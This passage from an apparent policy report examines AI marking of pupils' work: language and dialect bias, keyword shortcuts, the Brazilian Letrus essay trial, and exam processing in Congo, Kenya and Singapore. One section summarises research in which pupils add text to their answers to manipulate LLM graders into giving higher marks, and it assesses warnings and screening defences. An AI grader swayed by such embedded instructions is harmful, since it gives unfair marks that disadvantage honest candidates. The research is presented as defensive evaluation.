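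Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the writing and left the pupil out of it. They wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models marked every version out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar or style. The essays lost marks anyway:

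| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The largest average loss in mathematics was 0.4 marks, and the losses in programming were close to zero. This is reassuring for short factual answers, though most of the mathematics answers got nearly full marks, which left little room for differences to appear.

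The essay results probably overstate the bias. Jadhav and colleagues set one human score per question and didn't have people mark the rewritten versions. Turning an argument into slang can weaken it, so a teacher might also have taken marks off. The study used only 20 essay questions, and no pupil wrote the answers, so it is better evidence that an instruction to ignore style may fail than of how many marks a real pupil would lose.

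Besides adding an instruction, developers can separate the analysis of an answer from its scoring. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 models to detect specific things in an answer, such as a sensible way to resolve a disagreement, and a separate formula to turn these into a score. Walsh and Ivan added random typing errors to 545 short answers. The average score barely changed until about a third of the characters had errors, by which point a person would struggle to read the text. Walsh and Ivan work for the testing company that built the system. Their test also used random errors, which are easier to ignore than the consistent grammatical patterns of people writing in a second language or a dialect.

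Research on dialect bias has mostly studied African American English, using texts other than pupils' work. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge the writers of tweets that meant the same thing in African American and standard American English. The models showed more bias when they saw both versions together. If the same is true of marking, this is another reason to have software mark each script separately.

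None of these bias tests used answers in an African variety of English or French, and published tests of LLM marking on Nigerian, Ghanaian or Kenyan English are hard to find. GPT-4 marked pupils' reading answers well in Ghana, but those results do not show whether it would have given the pupils higher marks for the same ideas in British or American English.

The nearest evidence comes from *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), in which a scholar asked ChatGPT to rewrite a paragraph in Nigerian English and got Nigerian Pidgin, a different language. A model that confuses the two might treat standard Nigerian usage as a mistake, though writing in a variety of English is a different task from marking it. An exam board could test for this cheaply by having local teachers rewrite a few hundred real answers in British English without changing the content.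 Examiners could confirm that both versions deserve the same mark, and the software could then mark both.

### Keywords and length

A marker takes a shortcut when it rewards something that often accompanies a good answer instead of what the question requires. A University of Georgia study found this when Mixtral, an open model now several generations old, marked American middle-school science answers using rubrics it had written itself. Pupils had to show what happens to particles when they receive heat energy.

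Mixtral's accuracy was 33.5%, rising to just over 50% when it had rubrics written by people. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, explains that if a pupil mentioned a rise in temperature, Mixtral treated this as evidence that the pupil knew the particles were moving faster. A teacher couldn't tell from the same words whether the pupil knew this. Mixtral relied on such shortcuts especially when it had been given marked examples with no explanation of the marks.

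Newer models are much more accurate, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But any tool that lets a teacher photograph homework without supplying a mark scheme has to generate its own. Writing a good mark scheme takes time, which reduces the saving. A model that infers too much also accepts wrong answers, which is the more harmful kind of mistake in practice work.

Older essay-scoring programs were known for using length as a shortcut, but LLMs seem to depend on it less than people do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), essay length correlated at 0.73 with human scores and at a median of 0.42 with the scores of the LLMs tested. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar contrast on one set of essays (0.71 for human markers and 0.47 for the model), but on another set the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human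 markers.

These correlations don't prove that graders reward length for its own sake, because pupils with more to say write more. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content, using answers written by AI models. Longer answers to the same question got clearly higher marks. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875 out of 1. The longer answers to each question scored well because they met more of the criteria.

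### Padding and instructions to the grader

Padding works less well than it used to. Walsh and Ivan cite a test of an earlier scoring system in which repeating an essay's text raised its mark by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. In their own system, repetition lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but had no effect on marks. A memorised stock sentence raised the average slightly, to 3.28, so coaching pupils in set phrases might still raise marks a little.

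A newer weakness of LLMs is that a pupil's answer can include words meant to influence the grader, because the model receives the answer and the marking instructions as one piece of text. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested three kinds of attempt on five models, using 100 student answers to each of 30 questions. The added text didn't depend on the question, so a candidate could prepare it before an exam. It raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts on average.

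The models differed a lot in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted two of the three kinds almost completely, and sometimes gave the altered answers lower marks than the originals. The third kind often worked even on Claude. The two small open models were generally easier to manipulate than the commercial ones.

Li and colleagues tested two defences against gaming. The first, a warning in the marking instructions, changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but attempts to game the marking still succeeded more than 30% of the time with most models. The second was a separate program that screened answers before marking. With the better of the two main screening programs, the most effective kind of attempt still raised marks 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the grader.

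The published figures for that screening program imply that it also flagged about four honest answers in every 1,000. At that rate, a board with a million answers to mark would wrongly flag about 4,000, so it would need people to check flagged answers before accusing anyone of cheating.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with a grader that rejected over 90% of manipulation attempts. But in that test the manipulative text replaced the student's entire answer, leaving almost nothing to give credit for. Li and colleagues kept the original answer, which is closer to what a real candidate would do.

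A person reading the script would immediately notice most attempts to game an automated grader. Such attempts are therefore much more dangerous where the machine is the only marker, or where people see only the answers that software flags as uncertain, than where an examiner reads every script.

### Biased exams and shared errors

Supporters of automated grading can fairly reply that teachers are biased too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers overpraised minority pupils and held back criticism, much as the models did. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

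Exams can also be unfair before anyone marks them. The West African Senior School Certificate controls entry to higher education in Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Liberia and The Gambia. In an analysis republished as allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026), David Baidoo-Anu and Monsurat Raji examine its mathematics, English and science questions from 2019 to 2021 in Ghana and Nigeria. Many of the names and settings were Western. Some questions used difficult technical language without enough visual support, so a pupil who understood the subject could still get them wrong.

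Bias in the exam questions is a good reason not to treat current exam results as a perfectly fair standard. It is a weak argument for machine marking, because a pupil who misunderstands a question about an unfamiliar setting will lose the same marks whether a person or a program reads her answer. Baidoo-Anu and Raji analysed the questions but did not measure how many marks pupils lost because of them.

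Even where examiners and software are equally biased on average, examiners' separate errors partly cancel out across a group of pupils, or across the questions in one pupil's exam, while a program's shared error does not. Suppose 5,000 candidates write in a regional variety of English, and 100 examiners share their scripts equally. Some examiners are too harsh on that variety and some too generous, typically by 3 marks. If their errors are independent, the group's average mark will be wrong by about 0.3 (3 divided by the square root of 100). If one program marks all the scripts and is 3 marks too harsh, the average will be wrong by the full 3 marks.

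In the earlier pass-mark example, harshness of that size raised unfair failures from 47 to 92 per 1,000 pupils. Here that would mean about 225 more unfair failures, all in one group. Examiners who trained together may share some prejudices, so their errors won't cancel as fully as this, but they usually will to some extent.

The board could easily miss the program's error, which lowers the average across all 100,000 candidates by only 0.15 marks. A random check of 400 scripts would include about 20 from the affected group. If a person's mark and the program's typically differ by 7 marks on a single script, the average difference across 20 scripts has a margin of error of about 3 marks, as large as the bias. With 200 scripts from that group, the margin falls to about 1 mark. Boards therefore need to sample particular groups deliberately, which requires knowing which regions or schools the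 scripts came from.

Re-marking a script with the same program will almost certainly repeat any bias in the first mark, whereas a second human examiner may not share the first one's bias. A different program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automated judge and describes them in its subtitle as "wrong in the same places".

One advantage of a shared error is that a board can find it and fix it for everyone at once. The board can run thousands of paired answers through a program before the exam, which would be impractical with hundreds of examiners. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

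## School trials of automated marking and feedback

Researchers can't tell whether marking software helps pupils learn just from how closely its marks match a human's, so they have to give it to some schools and not others and compare how pupils do. The best evidence of this kind is still the trial that Ferman, Lima and Riva ran in 2019 in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. It tested two versions of essay-marking software, one fully automated and one that added paid human graders.

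### How the trial worked

The trial covered 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year pupils preparing for the essay in ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. According to Ferman and colleagues, private school pupils scored 43% higher than public school pupils on the essay in 2018, but only 13% to 21% higher on the multiple-choice papers.

The researchers sorted similar schools into blocks by region and past essay scores, and a computer randomly assigned the schools within each block. The AI-only version went to 55 schools and the version with human graders to another 55, while 68 comparison schools got neither. Assigning whole schools avoids mixing users and non-users in one class, where a teacher might pass on what they learned from the software to everyone. The state also sent 8,000 laptops to schools in all three groups, so the laptops can't explain a difference between the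 groups.

The Brazilian company Letrus made the software. Pupils typed five practice essays over the school year, on topics such as hunger in Brazil and freedom of expression online. As soon as a pupil submitted an essay, the software showed the number of words, spelling mistakes and informal expressions, with targets for approaching a perfect score. It also counted words associated with a policy proposal, because an ENEM essay must end by proposing a solution to the social problem in the question. A five-level bar gave a rough indication of the essay's quality.

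In the AI-only schools, pupils also immediately saw a predicted score out of 1,000 and a comment on each skill. The software picked each comment at random from a bank of comments suited to that score.

In the schools with human graders, the software hid its predicted score, and a grader marked the essay without seeing it. About three working days later, the pupil got a text message saying the final grade was ready. The grader also had to write a general comment and could annotate the essay. Letrus paid graders 3.50 reais per essay, about 85 US cents at the time.

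Teachers could watch their pupils' progress during each practice session and read all the marks afterwards. They could ignore those marks when deciding term grades. More than 95% of teachers in both groups used the software for every practice essay, and 75% to 80% of pupils submitted each one.

This was an essay-scoring program of the kind that predates LLMs, and it could not write a comment about a particular pupil's argument.

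### The gain in essay scores

Both versions raised essay scores by an average of 0.094 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.06. J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students' writing skills*, a case study from a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports this as 17 points out of 1,000. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to ahead of 53% or 54% of pupils. It closes about 9% of the gap between public and private schools. Google's charitable arm funded the trial through J-PAL.

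The average includes pupils in the treated schools who never submitted an essay. If they gained nothing, the gain for those who used the software was probably nearer 0.12.

The gains were uneven across the parts of the essay:

| Part of the essay | Marks available | Gain, AI only | Gain, with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language and structure | 400 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Use of the topic and argument | 400 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
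| Policy proposal | 200 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Whole essay | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations. Only the policy proposal showed a clear gain in both groups after correction for multiple comparisons. Based on the spread of marks in 2018, the proposal accounted for nearly half of the total gain, although it carries only a fifth of the marks.

Ferman and colleagues call the policy proposal the most sophisticated skill in the exam and found the result surprising. But pupils may simply have learned to include the expected parts of a proposal. In 2018, pupils at these schools averaged only 66 out of 200 for the proposal, against 117 for formal language, so many must have written a very thin proposal or none. The software counted proposal-related words in every practice essay and set targets for them. Including the expected parts is useful in an exam, but it isn't the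 same as reasoning better about social problems.

Results on other kinds of work fit this explanation. Pupils also wrote a story about a special moment in their lives on the same day as one of the two test essays, and the software had no detectable effect on their marks for it. However, the estimate for the AI-only version was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gain as large as the one on the exam essay. The researchers also detected no effect on reading, mathematics or science. These estimates are much more precise and make a loss of more than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely, so the extra essay practice doesn't seem to have lowered results in other subjects.

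### Who marked the essays

These results would be much weaker evidence if the software had also marked the final essays. Pupils who spend a year practising with a program can learn what raises its scores, such as longer words or certain connecting phrases, without writing any better. Ferman and colleagues criticise two earlier American trials for using the automated system's scores as their main outcome.

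In Espírito Santo, graders who had no part in the trial marked the two final essays. The education ministry's graders marked the official ENEM essay, and an outside testing firm marked an essay in the same format that the researchers had added to a state test about two weeks earlier. To give pupils a reason to try on the state test essay, the state told teachers to count it for 8% of the final grade in Portuguese.

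The researchers used two essays for three reasons. They feared that political upheaval at the exam authority would keep the official data from them. They could link the state essay to each pupil's earlier test scores, which the anonymous ENEM data did not allow. They also wanted to control the topic of one essay, in case the official topic resembled one that pupils had practised.

This last precaution was useful because pupils in the treated schools could have reused material from their last practice essay in the 2019 ENEM. The practice essay was about art and culture as a force for social change, and the ENEM topic was access to cinema in Brazil. However, the gain was similar on the state essay, which was about Brazilian Portuguese and national identity.

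Combining the essays gave 29,359 scores and a more precise estimate than either essay alone. The researchers seem to have planned this in advance, since *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Writing?* (Riva, Ferman and Lima, 2019), the trial's public registration, names the two essays together as the main outcome and describes the state essay as still to come. The registration also put the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect at around 0.1 standard deviations with one exam, or somewhat less with both. The gain was therefore close to the smallest that a trial with 178 schools could reliably detect, and a trial with 20 schools would very probably have missed it.

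### What the human graders added

On average, pupils with human graders scored just 0.006 standard deviations higher than pupils who used the AI-only version. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, concludes that human scorers were "not necessary to attain the same results".

The trial gives no evidence that human graders helped, but it isn't precise enough to rule out a benefit. The margin of error on the difference is more than 0.08 either way, so human graders could have nearly doubled the gain or nearly eliminated it.

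The AI-only version and the version with human graders were also more alike than they might seem. When a human grader chose a score for a skill, the system suggested a comment from the company's database, much as the AI-only version did automatically. Many pupils never saw the human grader's work. About 70% of those who submitted the first practice essay came back for the final grade, but only about half of those who submitted the fifth did.

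Pupils who had human graders valued the feedback more than those who had the AI-only version. In the comparison schools, 44% of pupils called the comments on their essays very useful. Human graders raised this share by 6 percentage points, and the AI-only version raised it by 1.

The AI-only version was still the sensible choice for a government on a tight budget. Human grading of five essays cost 17.50 reais per pupil in graders' pay alone and added no detectable benefit. The state later adopted the AI-only version for all its final-year pupils.

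### More writing and more discussion

The researchers feared that practice essays on the software would replace those teachers already set, and this partly happened. Pupils in the comparison schools reported writing an average of 4.9 practice essays during the year, and those in the treated schools reported about 1.4 or 1.5 more. But pupils in the treated schools submitted an average of nearly four essays each through the software, so more than half of these seem to have replaced essays they would have written without it.

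Pupils also got comments on about 4.7 essays and grades on about 5.4, compared with 3.4 and 3.7 in comparison schools. They discussed about 3.1 or 3.2 graded essays individually with their teachers over the year, up from 2.3.

The increase in discussion is the trial's main evidence for the argument that software frees teachers to do more valuable work. *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2021), a later version of the paper with the same main results, emphasises this increase more and concludes that teachers' work shifted towards "nonroutine activities".

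Pupils in the treated schools may have discussed more essays with teachers simply because more of their essays were graded. They discussed about 57% to 59% of their graded essays with a teacher, compared with about 62% in the comparison schools, so teachers were no more likely to discuss any given graded essay. The extra discussion is still good for pupils, and it shows that teachers didn't hand the whole job to the software.

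It is unclear how much of the gain came from automated marking. Along with the marks and comments, schools with the software got five ready-made essay topics, a timetable for writing the essays and encouragement from the state. Some of the benefit may have come just from writing more. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed another group of schools with the same topics and timetable but no automated feedback. A school that can't afford the software could try the topics and timetable for very little money.

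### Teachers' time

The AI-only version did not noticeably reduce teachers' workload. Language teachers in the comparison schools spent about six hours a week marking essays. Those with the AI-only version spent 16 minutes less, a difference well within the margin of error. They felt as short of time as teachers in the comparison schools and worked about as many hours outside school.

Teachers whose pupils had human graders reported some relief. Only 9% said they had far too little time to teach writing, compared with 23% in the comparison schools. They also worked 1.2 fewer hours a week outside school, out of about six, and their time spent marking essays fell by only 28 minutes, but both differences were within the margin of error.

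Even the fall in time pressure is uncertain because some teachers did not complete the survey. The share who didn't was about 12% in the comparison schools and roughly 8 percentage points higher in the schools with human graders. If the missing teachers were the busiest, those who answered in the schools with human graders would seem less pressed for time even if the graders had made no difference. Ferman and colleagues calculated how much this could distort the results. In the worst case, teachers with human graders felt more pressed for time than the comparison teachers and worked an hour longer outside school.

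The survey of about 270 teachers was also too small to rule out a useful time saving. The AI-only results are compatible with anything from nearly two hours less essay marking a week to nearly an hour and a half more.

J-PAL's summary says that teachers "shifted their work hours" from routine to nonroutine tasks with both versions, but the survey of hours doesn't support this. Teachers in both treated groups reported spending slightly less time on individual support than comparison teachers did, though these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a shift comes from pupils' reports of more discussions, which may have been short or taken place during lessons.

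Ferman and colleagues suggest that teachers with the AI-only version took on some of the work that paid graders did in the other schools. If so, the software improved pupils' essays without making their teachers' jobs easier. A ministry could reasonably buy it to improve pupils' writing, but should not count on it to give teachers time for another class.

### Without a teacher, or in a poorer school

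Every school that used the software also had language teachers, who set the essays, supervised the writing and talked to pupils about the results. The trial therefore can't show whether the software would have worked without them. Ferman and colleagues think it more likely that teachers made up for the software's weaknesses than that it would have worked alone. This is especially important for schools without a qualified language teacher, because they would be the most tempted to use the software as a substitute.

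Software may help more where teachers are overloaded. The AI-only version raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations in classes whose teacher taught more classes than the median, and by 0.06 in the others. The weakest pupils may benefit least. The quarter of pupils with the lowest language scores at the start gained 0.03, while the other three quarters gained 0.10 to 0.12. Neither pattern is statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of subgroups they examined, so both are only ideas to test in another trial.

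The Brazilian schools were also far better equipped than many of those with the worst teacher shortages. The state chose them partly for their readiness to use online technology. About 93% had broadband, only one was rural, and there was roughly one extra laptop for every two or three final-year pupils. In a school where 80 pupils share one teacher's phone, pupils would have to write on paper and somebody would have to photograph every page, which is extra work that the Brazilian teachers didn't have.

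Current LLMs can respond to what a pupil argued, so their feedback may well be more useful than a stock comment. They can also give wrong advice that sounds specific and convincing. The 2019 results are a reason to expect that better software could help, but they don't measure how much.

### The cancelled trial in Ceará and other trials

A much larger trial of the Letrus software was planned for the Brazilian state of Ceará from 2024 to 2026, with about 100,000 pupils from all years of upper secondary school. Researchers would have tracked whether the pupils went to university and found jobs. J-PAL reports that the trial was cancelled because USAID, the American government aid agency paying for it, closed in 2025. The registration of the 2019 trial had also listed university enrolment and employment as subjects for later papers, but none seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the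 extra 17 points helped any pupils get into university.

Another Brazilian trial would be closer to the needs of ordinary classrooms. *Impact of introducing AI technology on students' writing skills* (Barbosa and Ponti, 2023) is the registration for a three-month trial with 43 schools and about 3,200 sixth-graders in Alagoas, a poor state in the north-east. Teachers, not pupils, would upload the writing and get back an analysis of four aspects, along with teaching materials. The registration contains no results. The trial's main outcome is a score from an AI system trained on nearly 700,000 similar essays, so even a large gain might partly reflect pupils learning what such a system scores highly.

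Randomised trials of feedback from LLMs mostly measure something narrower than lasting improvement in writing. In one trial, middle school pupils who received AI-generated feedback revised their writing better and were more motivated than pupils who received none. But improving a draft with advice on the screen is easier than writing a better essay in an exam months later. The result also leaves open whether the software does better than a busy teacher's brief comment.

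The best-known trial of LLMs and teachers' time covered lesson planning, not marking. Adam and Lester (2025), in *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, report that science teachers in England who used ChatGPT with a guide cut their planning time by about 31%, though they used it less as the trial went on. Marking differs from planning because a teacher can reuse a good lesson plan but has to check each pupil's mark separately.

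In Africa and South Asia, recent trials have tested almost everything except marking:

- In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI-guided mathematics learning with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools.
- In Nigeria, researchers ran a randomised trial of after-school English sessions in Benin City, where pupils used ChatGPT with a teacher's guidance.
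- In Ghana, J-PAL describes a planned pilot in 40 schools in Greater Accra of Khanmigo, an AI assistant that teachers would use for tasks such as lesson planning.
- In India, Bhardwaj and Bhutoria (2026), in *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning*, registered a trial of AI-supported revision lessons in government schools in Rajasthan.

In the Rajasthan trial, researchers assigned 22 schools to use the software and 21 to revise without it. Before the first test, seven of the 22 withdrew because the government had sent their teachers to update the electoral roll. Bhardwaj and Bhutoria argue that the withdrawals had nothing to do with the software, but the remaining 15 schools may differ from the comparison group. The researchers also registered the trial only after collecting the data, so readers can't check whether the plans changed along the way.

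Published randomised trials of automated marking in African or South Asian schools are hard to find. The closest thing may be a 2025 pilot in 12 rural schools in Maharashtra, India, where a Gemini-based system marked the handwriting of 225 pupils in Marathi and English. A pilot of that size can show whether the system runs in a village school, but it is far too small to detect a gain like the one in Brazil.

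### What the trials leave open about exams

None of these trials tested whether software should mark a high-stakes exam, and a learning gain is very weak evidence that individual marks were accurate. If the software had marked half the practice essays 60 points too high and the other half 60 points too low, pupils might still have written more, noticed their spelling mistakes and remembered to include a policy proposal, which would have raised the average exam score. But an exam board that used those marks to allocate university places would have turned away many deserving pupils.

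Pupils also have less reason to game a practice mark than an exam mark. Teachers could ignore the software's scores, and a pupil who padded a practice essay to score higher would gain nothing when a person marked the exam. If the software marked the exam, the most useful practice would be whatever raised its scores, and schools with money for coaching would probably be the first to work out what did.

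An exam board could have software mark a full year's scripts alongside its examiners, since it could hardly assign candidates at random to a human or a machine when their certificates depend on the result. The examiners' marks would still decide the results, and the board could check which candidates would have had a different result from the software. How those candidates did in their first year at university would give some evidence of whether the examiners or the software had judged them better, but only for those who got in with the examiners' marks.

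## What has happened where automated grading is in use

A system in daily use shows how marking software performs with a million candidates, and whether teachers keep using it after the researchers leave. It also exposes rare failures that a trial can miss. If software badly mismarks one essay in 500, a study of 300 essays has about a 55% chance of missing the problem (0.998³⁰⁰). A state that marks half a million essays will get about a thousand such errors, and at least one will probably lead to a complaint.

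Results from daily use are much weaker evidence of the effects of marking software than controlled trials are. Governments rarely introduce the software on its own. They tend to buy scanners, open marking centres or redesign the exam in the same year, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which change caused any difference in results.

### Three months to three days in Congo

In August 2025, news reports credited AI with cutting the time to mark the Examen d'État (State Exam) in the Democratic Republic of Congo from three months to three days. Pupils take the exam at the end of secondary school and must pass it to enter university. According to The EastAfrican's *AI cuts exam marking time in Congo* (2025), the education ministry began publishing results three days after the exam ended. The speed surprised the public so much that the minister, Raïssa Malu, explained it to the cabinet.

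Most of the exam is multiple-choice. Kombo Yetilo (2012), in *L’administration publique congolaise aux prises avec les TIC*, describes four days of multiple-choice papers on general knowledge, languages, sciences and the pupil's specialist subjects. Pupils take a French essay, an oral and a practical exam earlier in the year. That description is old, but an undated language paper on the exam-preparation site Schoolap is also multiple-choice, with five options per question.

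The essay was also scheduled separately in 2025. Mukoko (2025) dates the essay to 2 June and the main papers to 28–31 July, so examiners had about eight weeks to mark essays before the main papers began. The ministry therefore probably spent the three days reading shaded answer sheets and adding up marks, which scanners have done elsewhere for decades.

Scanners weren't new in Congo either. Inspectors marked the main papers by hand until 2007, and the ministry introduced computerised marking in 2008:

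| Exam year | How the main papers were marked | Wait for the first results |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2007 | By hand, in Kinshasa | About 3 months |
| 2008 | By computer, in Kinshasa | Nearly 3 weeks |
| 2009 to 2011 | By computer, in Kinshasa | 2 weeks |
| 2025 | Faster scanners, some of them in the provinces, and AI software | 3 days |

The three-month waits in Kombo Yetilo's figures all come from the years of hand marking. The largest reduction on record, from three months to about three weeks, came 17 years before the AI software.

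The process had become slow again by 2024. Bayombo (2024) reproduces an official timetable of 55 days, from the arrival of the first trunks of scripts in Kinshasa to the final report. One reason may be that the number of candidates had grown from an average of about 300,000 a year to 962,887.

### Why the figures don't match

Malu also told the cabinet that new provincial scanning centres had cut processing times by 30% to 40%. Going from three months to three days would be a much larger cut, of about 97%. If the 2024 timetable is the right baseline, a 30% to 40% cut leaves 33 to 39 days.

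The figures most likely differ because they measure different things. The three days ended when the first results came out, while processing continued for other provinces.

The 2026 exam shows how large that difference can be. Radio Okapi, a radio station backed by the United Nations, reports in *Examen d’Etat 2026* (2026) that the first results appeared on 27 June, two days after the exam closed, and covered only four of the ministry's education provinces. The last provinces got theirs on the evening of 10 July, according to the station's *Dernière publication Examen d’État* (2026). They included the area around Goma, in the war-torn east, where candidates had waited more than ten days longer than those elsewhere.

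A candidate in Goma therefore waited 15 days, about as long as candidates in 2011 waited for the first results. According to a Radio Okapi story republished as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), 1,079,675 candidates were registered for the 2026 essay, in more than 3,000 exam centres. Publishing all their results in about two weeks is a big improvement on a 55-day timetable, but "three months to three days" compares the slowest years of the old system with the provinces that got their results soonest under the new one.

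### Faster scanners or AI

The EastAfrican reports that the minister credited the 30% to 40% cut to the provincial scanning centres, though she presented the centres as part of a wider AI reform. iAfrica credits the same cut to "AI automation". Readers of iAfrica's article would reasonably conclude that a government had measured what AI contributed to marking, but in The EastAfrican's account the figure is the effect of where the scanners were located.

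The ministry also says that processing became ten times faster. The new scanners alone could account for the whole gain, because they read 80 to 100 papers a minute instead of eight to ten. Suppose a million candidates each hand in one answer sheet on each of the four days, and 20 scanners run around the clock. Scanning the four million sheets would take about two weeks if each scanner read ten a minute, and less than a day and a half at 100 a minute.

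Scanning scripts in the provinces also saves transporting them. The 2024 timetable allowed 20 days for trunks of scripts to reach Kinshasa, in a country with very poor roads. Radio Okapi's *Examen d'État 2026 à Beni* (2026) links local scanning to the quick results planned for more than 6,000 candidates in the eastern city of Beni.

The AI's role is much less clear. The ministry calls its software S-Note Manager and describes it as automatic marking under the supervision of inspectors. It might recognise faint or badly erased marks that an ordinary scanner would misread, which would be useful but wouldn't save weeks. In *Exétat 2025 sur fond d’une correction assistée par l’intelligence artificielle*, a critique published days after the exam, the legal researcher Mobeka Ekabela (2025) approves of the human supervision but objects that the public had no clear information about how the software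 worked or how it had been tested. He calls for an independent public audit.

The ministry could settle the question fairly cheaply by scanning a few thousand old answer sheets on the new machines, marking them with both a simple threshold program and S-Note Manager, and comparing the results with marking by hand. If the software misread one sheet in 1,000, a test of about 3,000 sheets would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and an exam with four million sheets would have about 4,000 misread.

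The faster results could also have come from less checking. The 2024 timetable set aside a month to check results before publication. In 2025 the first results came out within three days, and Malu said inspectors had worked "day and night" to double-check them. The inspectors may have checked fewer results, or better software may have let them check as many in less time, but an outsider can't tell which without published error rates.

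In another story that allAfrica republished, the Congolese charity HERAPIN welcomes the regional scanning centres for speeding up results but warns that marking scripts close to home could encourage favouritism. It wants scripts from greater Katanga sent to greater Équateur, for example, and those from Kinshasa sent to Kisangani. Transporting them would take up some of the time saved. Where the connection allows, a centre could scan scripts locally and send only the images to inspectors elsewhere, though someone would still have to supervise the staff doing the scanning.

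Congo's experience is good evidence that a poor country can process a very large multiple-choice exam quickly, but it doesn't show that AI can mark Congolese pupils' writing. None of the ministry's figures covers the accuracy of essay marks, and reading shaded boxes wouldn't normally call for a language model.

### Kenya's junior school assessment

The Standard's *Government plans to monitor national examinations using AI* describes Kenya's plan to use AI to detect irregularities in national exams and track pupils' enrolment. Software that detects cheating may affect a pupil's result, but it doesn't mark answers. Kenya's plan therefore differs from Congo's use of AI in national exams, though the two countries are sometimes grouped together.

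The Kenya National Examinations Council has begun "processing and marking" scripts from this year's Kenya Junior School Education Assessment, according to Kihaki (2026) in *KNEC begins marking KJSEA scripts*. This could mean that scanners are reading answer sheets, examiners are marking written answers, or both.

A public breakdown of what machines and people each marked in 2025 and 2026 is hard to find, and so is any sign that software marked written answers in either year. Until the council publishes a breakdown, Kenya should not be counted as having automated the marking of pupils' writing. The breakdown could simply give the share of marks on each paper that came from a scanner, an examiner and any other software.

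### The Brazilian platform after its trial

The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo kept using the Letrus essay software after testing it in 2019. J-PAL reports that the state chose the AI-only version because it cost less for a similar gain, and because officials thought instant feedback kept pupils interested. In 2022 the state announced it would extend the software to final-year pupils in all its public schools, and it now pays for this from its own budget. More than 28,000 pupils enrolled in 2024.

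Enrolment figures overstate how many pupils use the software. On average, 50% of pupils submitted essays through it in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 75% to 80% for each practice essay in the trial. If the rate was still 60% in 2024, about 17,000 of the 28,000 enrolled pupils used the software to write.

Lower use probably means a smaller average benefit. If the trial's gain of 17 points went entirely to the pupils who submitted essays, and pupils who submit them now gain just as much, the average gain for all pupils would be about 11 points at the 2022 rate of use and 13 at the 2023 rate. The average could be lower still if the pupils who kept using the software were keen writers who would have practised anyway.

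Some decline was to be expected, because the trial schools were well equipped and the expansion followed a pandemic that had cut pupils off from school computers. A ministry considering buying similar software should still plan for a somewhat smaller benefit than the trial's and ask the supplier for the number of essays submitted, not the number of accounts.

It is now difficult to establish whether the expansion has improved pupils' essays, because every public school in the state has the software and there is no group of similar schools without it. The state could have kept a comparison group for a time by drawing lots to decide which schools got the software first. This would have added little difficulty, since some schools had to wait anyway.

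Letrus has also spread to other states. Foundations paid for it in some schools in Mato Grosso do Sul and Alagoas in 2021, and in 2024 the company signed direct agreements with Mato Grosso and Goiás. This expansion is fair evidence that officials find the product attractive, but it adds little evidence about learning, because the company uses the same 2019 trial to persuade each new state.

### Markly in Singapore

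Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a marking tool that leaves the teacher responsible for the result. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it, and that some secondary schools are trying it in English, history and social studies. Markly drafts comments on content and points out language errors, and teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions before pupils see them.

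Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could imitate his style. His class was on its sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He estimates that six rounds would take nearly a whole term to mark by hand, but take three weeks with Markly.

Without Markly he would presumably have set fewer drafts, so his estimate does not measure time saved. He describes more feedback for pupils, and possibly about as much work for himself. Markly can give grades, but he leaves that function off so that pupils concentrate on improving the draft, and he grades the final version himself without AI. One of his pupils told Tushara that the software sometimes uses complicated terms, while he explains her weak spots in a way she understands.

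The arrangement depends on a teacher having time to review the comments. For a class of 80, six drafts per student would mean 480 sets of comments. At one minute each, checking them would take eight hours for a single assignment, not counting the time needed to photograph the pages. A teacher with five such classes would have to set fewer drafts or stop reading the comments. The ministry has not finished assessing the pilot and plans to do so before deciding how and when schools will use the tool.

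### Texas and the rise in zeros

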